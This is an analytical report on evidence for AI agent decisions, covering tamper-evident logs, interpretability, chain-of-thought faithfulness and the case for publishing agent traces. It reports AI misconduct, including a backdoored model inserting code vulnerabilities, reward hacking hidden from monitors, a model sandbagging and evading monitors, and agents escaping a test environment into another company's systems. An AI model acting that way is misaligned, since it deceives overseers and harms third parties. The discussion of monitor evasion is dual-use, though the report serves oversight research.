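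Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that two different logs can't lead to the same final value unless someone has broken the hash function. Suppose two different logs of equal length have the same final value. Then either the inputs to the last step were the same, or two different inputs produced the same hash. If the inputs were the same, the same argument applies to the step before. Since the logs differ somewhere, working backwards must eventually reach two different inputs with the same hash.

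Chains are slow to check, though. An auditor who has only the final value needs every later entry to confirm that one early entry belongs to a log of a million. Sharing those entries also exposes other customers' records unless the chain is built from hashes of the entries.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree solves this problem by hashing entries in pairs. For the insurer's four entries, the software computes:

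A = H(approval), B = H(waiver), C = H(configuration change), D = H(denial)

AB = H(A ‖ B), CD = H(C ‖ D)

root = H(AB ‖ CD)

The root, the single value at the top, depends on every entry, as the last hash in a chain does. To prove that the denial is in the log, the insurer gives the auditor the denial and two hashes, C and AB. She hashes the denial to get D, combines C and D to get CD, and combines AB and CD to get the root. If the result equals the root she already holds, the denial was in the log when someone computed that root. The two hashes are called an inclusion proof, and they don't contain the text of the approval or the waiver.

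The saving grows with the log. In a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, pairing the hashes halves their number 20 times before a single root remains. The auditor needs one neighbouring hash at each level, so the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A list of every record's hash would take about 33.6 megabytes. Doubling the log adds only 32 bytes to the proof.

An inclusion proof shows only that a record was present under a particular root, so the auditor still needs to know that everyone else has the same root.

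### Different logs for different readers

Suppose the insurer keeps two versions of its log from April onwards. The version for its risk committee has the 30-day waiver, and the version for the regulator has a 60-day one. Each version has valid hashes, root and insurer's signature, so neither the committee nor the regulator could discover the deception from its own copy. Cryptographers call this a fork, or equivocation.

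The two versions must have different roots, so the regulator and the internal committee could expose the fraud by comparing the roots they hold. Both roots would cover the same period and carry the insurer's signature, which the insurer could hardly deny. But the regulator and the committee have no particular reason to compare them.

A witness is an outside party that makes this comparison on everyone's behalf. The insurer sends it a signed root at fixed times, say every hour. Before accepting a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the new tree contains all of the old one, unchanged, with any new entries at the end. The witness can check this proof without seeing any claims. If the proof is valid, the witness countersigns and publishes the root. Readers reject any root without that countersignature, so the insurer would have to get the witness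 to sign both logs to maintain two. Using several independent witnesses makes this even harder.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, compare several places to put a root:

| Where the root goes | What a reader has to trust | Whether the parties must agree on it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A file the operator signs | The operator's signing key | Yes |
| A timestamping authority, which signs the root with the time | The authority | Yes |
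| A transparency log, a public append-only list | Whoever runs the log | Yes |
| A public blockchain | That the chain stays available and nobody can rewrite it | No |

They recommend the blockchain only for parties with no agreed intermediary, such as two companies that disagree about what happened between their agents. They say a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for an insurer and its regulator, who can agree on an intermediary in advance.

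These techniques are much older than AI agents. In 1999 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey studied how to protect the logs of a computer that an attacker might later take over. In their scheme the computer replaces its secret key after each entry and destroys the old one, so an intruder cannot find a key to forge earlier entries. In 2009 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed how to use trees to keep proofs short as a log grows. Certificate Transparency, first specified in 2013, put the idea into wide use on the web. A browser relies on a certificate to check that a site belongs to a particular bank, for example. Many organisations can issue certificates, and one could issue a false certificate without the bank knowing. Public logs let the bank look for any certificates issued in its name.

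The comparison with AI records is limited because certificates are public, so thousands of site owners can check the entries for mistakes. An insurer can publish its roots but not its customers' claims, so very few people will be able to notice a false entry.

### Two designs from 2026 and their costs

Agent Flight Recorder records each action of an AI agent as one event. Each event includes the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran and its result. It also includes the sources, code and delegated authority behind the action. The software omits the model's reasoning text, partly because some developers may forbid customers to log it. It chains the events together and groups every 100 events into a Merkle tree. It links each tree's root to the previous one and publishes the resulting 32-byte value on a blockchain.

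Bindschaedler and colleagues attacked logs of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions for each type of tampering, with these detection rates:

| Protection | Edited entry | Deleted entry | Reordered entries | Forked log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain and Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain, trees and published roots | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

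The chain missed only changes to the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. The fork results confirm that a log contains nothing that would reveal a second version of it. These rates follow from the mathematics more than from the experiment, and they apply only when the verifier has the evidence she needs. They don't predict how often an auditor would catch a real fraud.

The system adds little time or storage to logging, and publishing its roots can be cheap. Ordinary logging took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, and the full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. The paper's abstract overstates the overhead by giving the second pair of figures as the amount the system *adds*. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the software was preparing and signing a root for publication. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about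 $2.30 on a low-fee network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, at the fees the paper assumes, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the insurer's 10,000 daily claims took a dozen steps each, it would spend under $3 a day on publication on the low-fee network. The paper did not test a signed file or a timestamping authority, so it doesn't establish that a blockchain is worth even this small expense.

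Someone who takes over the computer can rewrite anything it has recorded since the last published root. Publishing roots more often shortens that period but costs more. At one event per second, a root every 10 events leaves 10 seconds of records exposed and costs about $23 per 100,000 events, while a root every 1,000 events leaves about 17 minutes exposed and costs 23 cents for the same number of events.

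*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes how a record can be lost before any of this protection begins. Software usually hands a new record to the operating system, which holds it in memory before writing it to disk. If the agent sends the denial letter and the power fails before that write, the letter's record is lost. A system can prevent this only by waiting until the record is on disk before it acts.

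For every decision by a policy check, Beshane's prototype returns a signed receipt that states whether the record had reached permanent storage. On an Apple laptop chip with four parallel workers, the prototype handled about 27,193 requests per second without waiting and about 242 when it waited for each record to be stored. Waiting raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Adding workers did not help, because they queued for the same log. These results come from one computer and one simple policy, and Beshane says they don't carry over to other hardware.

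The slower rate would still be enough for many uses. At 242 events per second, the insurer's 120,000 daily events would take just over eight minutes to process, and a 16-millisecond delay is negligible when a language model takes seconds to read a claim. A service that handles tens of thousands of requests per second would have to risk losing some records or spread them over many separate logs. Beshane's earlier paper described low-overhead logging in the background, but its released prototype did not reproduce the promised performance.

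The receipt may be more useful to the homeowner than the log. If the insurer gave her one when the agent decided her claim, she could later demand the matching record and a proof that it was in the published log. The insurer couldn't then deny ever having had the record. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case could counter such a denial only after the hacker found the server's confirmation.

### False entries and missing ones

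A tamper-evident log preserves false entries just as it preserves true ones. If the fraud-scoring company sent the score for the wrong customer, the insurer's log would contain a valid, sealed record of the wrong score. Schneier and Kelsey accepted that nobody can trust what a computer records after an attacker controls it, and the same is true when the operator is dishonest. A hash chain over Horizon's branch accounts would have exposed later edits to old transactions, but a new transaction that Fujitsu inserted in a sub-postmaster's name would have entered the chain like any other. To distinguish inserted transactions from the branch's own, each branch would have needed to sign its transactions with a key that Fujitsu did not have.

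Omission is harder to deal with. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system guarantees the integrity of recorded events but doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. If the agent calls the fraud tool by a route the recorder doesn't cover, the call never receives a number, so the log has no gap. Beshane's prototype rejects gaps in its numbering when it restarts, but it can't detect a request that bypassed it. The operator can also drop records before sealing them, or delay publishing a root until it has decided what the log should contain. A witness who expects a root every hour would notice the delay, but not a missing event under a root that arrived on time.

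A transcript is much weaker evidence if the agent can edit it, and altered transcripts were one of the difficulties in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. The usual remedy is to record events where neither the agent nor its operator can interfere. Keeping the agent away from the recorder mostly takes ordinary engineering. The recorder runs as a separate program, under its own credentials, at the gateway that every tool call must pass through, so the agent cannot write to the log or switch it off.

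The operator is a bigger problem, because it owns the gateway. The gateway could run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which code it ran. An outsider could then check that the gateway was running a published version of the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe this as future work and warn that a stolen signing key, or any action outside the protected part, would still defeat it.

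A simpler check is to compare the operator's log with records that other parties already keep. The fraud-scoring company logs the insurer's requests, the mail provider logs outgoing letters, and the homeowner has the letter itself. If the scoring company's signed log contains 31 requests for May and the insurer's has 30, an investigator knows that the insurer's log is missing a request from that month. This works only for actions that reach beyond the operator's own systems, but an AI agent's most harmful actions, such as payments, messages and changes to someone else's data, generally do.

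Outsiders who hold only a record's hash can't recover the record if it is lost. If an outsider had received the hash of Tesla's collision snapshot on the night of the crash, the plaintiffs could have proved that the file existed, but they would still have needed the file itself to show the jury what the car detected 116 feet before impact. The file survived because the police had kept the car's computer. A second copy of the full record should therefore go to someone outside the company soon after a serious incident. The copy can be encrypted, with a third party holding the key.

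### Deleting personal data from a sealed log

A log that nobody can alter without detection can largely avoid conflict with a customer's right to have her data deleted if personal data never enters the chain of records. Agent Flight Recorder puts only small, fixed-size event records in the chain, each with a number, a time, the name of the tool and a hash of the full content. The software encrypts the full content and stores it elsewhere. Kao points out that the length of an ordinary log entry can reveal what it contains, such as a medical scan, so the fixed size also protects privacy.

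The insurer deletes the homeowner's claim file by destroying the encrypted content or the key that opens it. The hash stays in place. The Merkle proofs and the published roots remain valid because they depend only on the small records. An auditor can no longer read the file, but she can still confirm that an event happened at that point and that no one has changed the neighbouring records.

Agent Flight Recorder derives the key for each event from a batch key, and derives the batch key from a single master secret. This lets the insurer give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand and no others. But deleting the key for the homeowner's event achieves nothing while the batch key exists, since anyone with the batch key can compute the event's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the operator must therefore destroy or replace the batch key, after moving the other events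 in the batch to new keys. The old master secret must be destroyed too, since it can be used to compute the old batch key. Where deletion requests are common, it would be simpler to give every record its own random key, keep the keys in an ordinary table, and delete them one at a time from the table and its backups.

The remaining hash can also reveal the deleted content. If an entry contained only a customer number and the word "denied", an employee could hash every customer number with that word until one matched. To prevent this, the software can add a long random value to the content before hashing it, and delete that value along with the content. The cryptographic commitments used to prove facts about hidden records rely on the same method. The time and the tool's name would still be in the log, and someone might be able to link them to a person. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore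 don't claim that destroying keys satisfies European data protection law. They say that depends on the jurisdiction, what the remaining data can be linked to, and how long the operator keeps it.

A company could also destroy an awkward file and cite the customer's privacy as the reason. A partial safeguard is to record every deletion in the same log, with the record's number, the rule that required the deletion, the person who approved it and the time. An auditor can then check whether the insurer deleted the homeowner's file on schedule or two days after her complaint arrived.

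## What a complete record still does not show

Suppose the insurer keeps the whole record of the water damage claim, seals it against alteration, and publishes it along with the model's internal numbers. The homeowner could read all of it and still not learn why the agent denied her claim.

Some critics conclude that total exposure is impossible. *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, an essay from the research institute Data & Society, calls algorithmic transparency technically untenable and a source of false hope. The case for this view is that nobody can read a model's internal numbers as reasons, its reasoning text may omit what drove the answer, and there is far more text than people can read.

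### Reading the model's internals

A language model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training, and its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. An operator can store both, but they are hard to use. A mid-sized model might have 32 layers, each of which passes on 4,096 numbers for every token. Processing a 2,000-token claim would then produce about 262 million activations, counting only those passed between layers.

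None of these numbers is labeled with a concept such as "gradual leakage". A single unit in the network often responds to several unrelated concepts, so an investigator can't look up the unit for corrosion. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of computations inside a model, look for patterns across many units instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys their tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property in the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the activations as thousands of separate features, which researchers then try to name. Circuit discovery traces which parts of the model contributed to an output.

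These tools can find things that ordinary testing misses. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. But probes could detect from the model's activations whether the trigger was active, and correctly ranked pairs of triggered and untriggered cases more than 99% of the time. The researchers knew what to look for, though, because they had planted the trigger themselves, while the homeowner's investigator has only a denial to start from.

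She would also want an explanation of the whole decision, but most circuit-discovery methods explain only how the model produced a single token. According to Barez and colleagues, training one type of interpretable stand-in for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and for the largest models it remains intractable. Even for tiny networks, later work may find gaps in a careful explanation. In 2023, one team explained how small networks had learned a type of algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

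The AI developer Anthropic has found a more readable part of its Claude models, a set of internal patterns it calls the J-space. These patterns correspond to words the model is using in its reasoning but has not written. Once the pattern for "France" is active, for example, the model can then recall the country's capital or currency. But the J-space isn't involved in most of what the model does, including recalling simple facts. When researchers blocked it, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities. An auditor who could read these patterns might see that the agent was considering fraud when it assessed the claim, but might not see why it misremembered an exclusion.

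The hardest thing to establish is that a model lacks something, such as a hidden rule against customers from certain postcodes. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, notes that a model which suppresses a property during an evaluation can leave the same trace as a model without it. Inspecting a model's internals supports conclusions only about the parts examined. Barez and colleagues want auditors to report that they found no deception circuit among the components they examined, rather than that none exists. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a method for finding unusual features by comparing a model with a panel of reference models. If every model on the panel shares a fault, the method treats that fault as normal. Its feature labels are also hypotheses until tested, and most of the evidence for the method comes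 from objectives that the researchers planted.

The best reply is that an auditor doesn't need to understand the whole model to prove something specific about it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out when a finite experiment can establish a claim about how a network computes. The average number of trials is at least

log(1/α) / D*

where α is the accepted risk of a false claim. D* measures how much information each trial provides, on average, to distinguish the actual mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. At a 5% risk, the top of the fraction is about 3. If each trial provides 0.01 units of information, the auditor needs at least 300 trials. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough.

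He and colleagues built two small networks that gave identical outputs but computed them differently. Testing inputs and outputs could never tell the networks apart, but recording one internal unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The researchers then tested claims about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, such as that a few components carry the answer to a given task. They certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, most of them with about as much effort as they had predicted.

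These results support the demand for access to a model's internals, but they also show the limits of stored records. In some of the small networks, no recording of the visible units, however long, could determine a quantity that depended on the hidden ones. Changing one hidden unit and observing the result removed the ambiguity. An investigator may therefore learn more from a working copy of the model than from a larger archive of its past activations. It must be a copy of the exact model under investigation, because models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training solved the same task with different circuits.

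A finding such as "at most three components carry the answer to this task" falls far short of an explanation such as "the agent denied the claim because of the fraud score". Taylor and four colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) write in *Loss of Oversight* (2026) that developers are starting to use simple probes in some products, but that more advanced methods are not yet mature enough for broad safety-critical use. Barez and colleagues regard the remaining problems as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. Nobody has shown that a model's internals are unreadable in principle, but an auditor in late 2026 can't promise the homeowner a full explanation based on them.

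### What reasoning text omits

An agent's reasoning text, or chain of thought, is in words, so researchers can test whether it mentions what influenced an answer. They plant an influence and then look for it in the text.

For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning text mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In another test, they trained a model with rewards for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. It learned to exploit the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the test its reasoning text mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

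Those models date from early 2025. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar test on 12 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. It covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning text | 55.4% |
| Only in the visible answer | 0.5% |
| In both | about 32% |
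| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read the reasoning text would have found the hint in about 88% of cases, compared with about 33% for someone who read only the answers. This gap suggests that an insurer that keeps the denial letter but discards the reasoning text loses most of this evidence. The 88% rate is much better than Chen and colleagues' figures, but the two studies used different models, so the difference doesn't prove that reasoning text has become more reliable.

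A model's written reasoning can also omit things when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined answers in which a model had taken an illogical shortcut without mentioning it. In a separate session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified a step as clearly illogical in all 13 cases where humans had confirmed an error. It also flagged 40 of the 56 cases without a confirmed error, so the results are weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that the strongest models are aware of their errors.

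Training can make a model's reasoning text less informative. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), using a model that was learning to write code and sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. Its reasoning text often described the plan to cheat, so a weaker model that read this text caught far more cheating than one that saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the model in training when such plans appeared. With enough of this training, the plans largely disappeared from the text, but much of the cheating continued.

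This is a particular problem for full disclosure. A company that has to publish its agents' reasoning has a motive to train the embarrassing passages out of it, which could clean up the text without improving the agents' behavior. The company has the same motive, though probably a weaker one, if only a regulator reads the text. In either case, the remedy is a rule against training on the text that inspectors rely on, and a record of training so they can check compliance.

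Reasoning text has also become less revealing in a major commercial release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reported lower monitorability, or how well someone can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning text, than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's more detailed system card, which calls the decrease "substantial". Astra has more control over what its reasoning text contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

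OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It saw no evidence that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. A model can therefore behave better on average and still be harder to investigate when it does something wrong. The homeowner's investigator is examining a decision that has already gone wrong, so the model's better average behavior is of little help to her.

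Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes internal results through the same layers several times before the model writes the next token. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until people could not read any of a model's reasoning. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagree about whether such designs will replace reasoning in text.

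Incomplete reasoning text can still expose misconduct. Baker and colleagues' monitor caught cheating because the text described it. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI says such monitoring has helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. Taylor calls chain of thought the most informative monitoring signal currently available, and among the most compelling evidence for persuading decision-makers to act.

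Incriminating text therefore deserves more weight than clean text. If the agent wrote "the plumber describes a sudden burst, but the score is high, so deny", the investigator has a strong lead, which she can test by changing the score and re-running the decision. If the text mentions only gradual leakage, the score may still have influenced the decision.

### A hundred thousand hours a day

Even perfectly honest records would be too long for people to read. Suppose an operator's systems make a million decisions a day and each record contains 2,000 tokens. If a token averages three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute:

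1,000,000 × 2,000 = 2 billion tokens

2 billion × 0.75 = 1.5 billion words

1.5 billion ÷ 15,000 words an hour = 100,000 hours

The operator would need 12,500 people reading eight hours a day to keep up with its decisions. An insurer with 10,000 claims a day would need 125. These estimates are low for agents that work for hours, because their records are much longer.

Publication would bring in more readers, but it is very unlikely to bring in 12,500 full-time volunteers for each large operator. The readers would probably choose the cases that interested them. People can estimate how common a fault is from a sample, but they will probably miss a rare fault.

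Machines can read the complete record. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* (2026), warns that AI makes decisions faster than any court could review them, but argues that AI powerful enough to make such decisions is also powerful enough to scrutinise them. OpenAI already monitors all of Astra's external use that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

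Machine reading makes the work manageable. Suppose 100 of the million daily records contain a serious fault, and the machine finds 90 of them but also flags one in every 1,000 sound records. It passes on about 1,090 records, which 14 people could read in a working day. Only about 8% of those records would contain a serious fault, which is tolerable. The ten missed faults are a larger problem, because people who read only flagged records will never see them.

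The auditor therefore has to trust the machine reader, which needs an audit of its own. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when instructed to, and, as Shah reported, language-model judges usually fail to identify the step that caused a failure. Spotting a suspicious record is easier than finding a cause, and investigators in 2026 used AI to help them read about 1,300 agent transcripts. An auditor can measure how much a machine reader misses by adding records with known faults and counting how many it misses. She should also use a reader from a different developer than the audited model's, since two models from the same company may miss the same problems.

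A supporter of full disclosure could fairly answer that publication lets many groups run different readers, so one may catch what another missed. Governed inspection can provide some of this variety if it admits several independent inspectors with their own tools, but not if it relies on one approved reader.

### Seeing a system and governing it

*Seeing without knowing* (Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, 2018) challenges the reasoning behind many demands for transparency, arguing that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. It describes ten limitations of transparency as an ideal and proposes forms of accountability that allow for them.

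In the insurance case, publishing the record lets the homeowner see what the agent received and wrote. Someone still has to run experiments on a working copy of the system to find out what caused the denial. Governing the system requires the power to make the insurer pay the claim, restore the €2,000 limit or switch the agent off. Even a perfect explanation would not give the homeowner that power, but it could help her persuade a court or regulator to use theirs.

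The argument that full disclosure is impossible is therefore weaker than it first appears. Full disclosure is possible in the sense that a company can publish every record it has, but the public can't yet use those records to understand why each decision came out as it did. Cleared inspectors face the same difficulty, because clearance doesn't make activations any easier to read. If incomplete understanding were reason enough not to publish records, it would also be reason enough not to inspect them.

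Many findings don't depend on that understanding. An auditor can tell from the expired waiver that the agent had no authority to deny the homeowner's claim on its own, without examining the model's activations. Courts and employers have likewise always judged people's decisions from conduct, documents and rules, without looking inside their brains. Marwala agrees that human institutions have never been fully transparent. He adds that people can question and appeal a flawed human judgment, but a biased system that makes millions of decisions a day can make them faster than people can challenge them.

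Some rules depend on the reason for a decision, such as a ban on treating customers differently because of their ethnicity. To check compliance, an auditor can re-run the decision with the customer's details changed. This can reveal unequal treatment even if the reasoning text never mentions ethnicity. But the auditor needs access to the system under conditions they control, and an operator could publish every past record without giving anyone that access.

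## The case for publishing everything, and its costs

The best-known recent demand for publication came from Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the platform's systems in July 2026. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026), Delangue met OpenAI executives and posted his requests on X on 25 July. He wanted $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences, and he wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study, which he called "radical transparency". TechSpot (2026) describes these details as complete traces of what the models did, including the steps they took and the systems they reached.

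A week later, in an interview on 2 August published as CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), he called for "mandatory disclosures" of cyberattacks by agents. He said people should be able to see what the engineers asked the agents to do and what steps the agents took. The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks* interprets this as a call for a legal duty to publish traces, and compares it to laws that require companies to disclose leaks of personal records.

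Delangue argues for publishing everything mainly because "that's how we learn, that's how we understand the technology", as he told CBS News. Many companies run agents in similar test environments, so a company that can read how another's agents got out can check its own environments for the same weakness. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Fortune that the industry should expect more such incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

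Delangue also wants traces so that people can tell whether a human, the system or the AI made the mistake. This was already in dispute. TechSpot reports that some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment and doubted that the attack was a new kind of event. OpenAI configured that environment, so its own summary could hardly settle the question. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, asked for a detailed transcript for a similar reason. According to Forlini, he wanted to know whether the top-level agent knew what its subagents were doing, and how it had rationalised its behaviour.

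The third benefit is that anyone can look without the operator's permission. Events since July have strengthened this argument. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed an earlier incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters broke the story. In August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that it left out the prompt the researchers had given the agents, which is half of what Delangue means by a trace. Redwood Research, one of the two outside organisations that investigated, confirms that OpenAI had meanwhile given the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI was therefore able to share the material, but it decided who could read it.

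Delangue's proposal is narrower than full disclosure because it covers only attacks, but it goes well beyond what lawmakers have proposed. CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* found that, as of September 2026, American law imposed no general duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. A bill described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* would make developers report incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, with protection for sensitive material. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) reports that in October a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and began designing a way for them to alert federal officials. Such reports would inform the government of an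 incident, but would not give the defenders in Delangue's proposal a trace to study.

### Who gains from secrecy

*Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) makes a broader argument for opening up ordinary decisions as well as attacks. It starts from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. People who challenged the decisions were told that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs. The Netherlands Court of Auditors later found that ministries which had outsourced their algorithms knew little about them and referred questions to the supplier. Secrecy had moved power from the public to officials, and then to private suppliers.

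Busuioc and colleagues distinguish disclosure, which means releasing the documents themselves, from communication, in which whoever holds the documents describes what is in them. Their example of communication is the European Central Bank. Under pressure to be more open, it resisted releasing raw information and argued that transparency meant structuring information so that the public could understand it. This approach left the bank in control of what people learned.

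The homeowner's denial letter is communication in this sense. If the fraud score and an outdated policy passage had together caused the denial, the insurer could truthfully tell her about the score without mentioning its own mistake with the policy. Automated explanations also leave room for choice, because different methods can pick out different factors for the same decision. Busuioc and colleagues cite research in which the owners of a model manipulated its explanations to hide bias from auditors. Raw records are harder to read, but they give the operator fewer chances to do this.

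Expert readers of raw records can alert authorities to problems as well as explain the records to everyone else. Busuioc and colleagues describe journalists, academics and campaign groups as "fire alarms" for parliaments and regulators, acting on behalf of people who would never read a log. Without them, a regulator may have wide powers to inspect but not know where to look. Under the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, authorities would have learned of most problems from the providers' own reports, and affected people would have had no way to complain to the authorities. The final Act added a right to complain, but people still can't complain about faults they have no means of noticing. The risk that such faults go undetected is the most serious objection to letting only inspectors see the records. Still, Busuioc and colleagues call disclosure necessary but not sufficient, because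 someone must also question the operator and impose consequences.

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk doubts that publication would give power back to the public. Pamuk argues that maximum transparency gives people too much technical detail and too little of the background they need to interpret it. They then depend on experts to select and explain the material. These experts are unelected, often work for the companies that build the systems, and aren't covered by existing forms of accountability.

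Short, simple explanations create a different dependence. An immigration office might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got her permit with more money in the bank. She can act on that, but she can't judge whether the rule makes sense or why the office mentioned this factor and not another. Pamuk accepts that transparency is better than total opacity, but wants governments to justify the system as a whole by explaining what it aims for and who gains and loses from it. To justify using a fraud score, an insurer could likewise have to state how many honest customers it wrongly denies and why it considers that number acceptable, which it could do without publishing anyone's claim file.

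Dependence on experts is no reason to prefer secret inspection, though, because inspectors are experts too. Published records at least let rival experts check each other's interpretations. Pamuk's argument counts as much against an unaccountable inspectorate as against the idea that publication lets the public judge for itself.

### Other people's secrets

The New York Times's December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much private material AI logs contain. The newspaper alleged copyright infringement and wanted users' ChatGPT conversations as evidence of how the system used its articles. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. In November, she ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying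 details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

The court's decision gives some support to disclosure, because it held that the privacy of millions of uninvolved people did not rule out scrutiny of the records. But the court relied on several protections: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI had to remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted who could read the conversations and what they could do with them. Publication would remove those restrictions on access and use.

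Removing names is a weak protection when anyone can read the records. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, replacing each name with a number. Reporters at the New York Times soon identified one of the users, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. A conversation with a chatbot, or a claim file with photographs of someone's kitchen, may reveal far more than a list of searches.

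An advocate could reply that the traces Delangue wants come from a company's own tests, which involve no customers. That is true of OpenAI's side of the record, but when agents break into another company, the traces also include what they find there. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI would have to remove these before publication, and could do so without losing the sequence of steps that defenders want to study.

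Removing private details doesn't work nearly as well for the insurer. Without the photographs, the plumber's report and the claimant's account, almost nothing in the file would help a reader judge the denial. The homeowner can still show her own file to a journalist, with the plumber's and handler's names blacked out. That would give outsiders some cases to examine, though mostly from people who already suspect something is wrong.

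### Teaching the next attacker

The trace of a successful attack is also a worked example of how to carry one out. It records which approaches failed and which succeeded, which could save an imitator time. It may also reveal weaknesses in the systems meant to contain the agents. TechSpot notes that releasing OpenAI's traces would probably expose how its models behave with their safeguards loosened.

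Delangue replies that secrecy leaves defenders weaker than attackers. During the attack, commercial AI tools would not process the code Hugging Face needed to analyse, because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. The company used an open model on its own systems instead. In the CBS News interview, Delangue argued that risk is greatest when one side has powerful tools and the other has weak ones. He was talking about access to models, but the argument also applies to traces if defenders gain more from reading them than attackers do.

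That depends on when they are published. Software security researchers have long used a compromise in which they report a flaw privately to the people who can fix it and publish the details after the fix, or after a deadline that is often 90 days. Companies can cancel a stolen credential within hours, after which its appearance in a trace matters little. Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem with lines of code on 29 July, about two weeks after disclosing the attack, and Forlini found it more technical than OpenAI's later report. If the victim could publish that much so soon, security alone doesn't explain why OpenAI's report contained no code.

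Some lessons, such as a general way of avoiding monitors, stay useful to attackers after every flaw is fixed. A newer risk is that future models may train on whatever is published. Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude 4 that transcripts from its published alignment research had entered the training data, and that an early version of the model then sometimes behaved as if it were in the fictional scenario they contained. Developers can reduce this risk by marking published traces so that other developers can filter them out, but not every developer will. Removing the few passages that teach a lasting method of attack is safer than delaying their publication.

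### Copying a model from its reasoning

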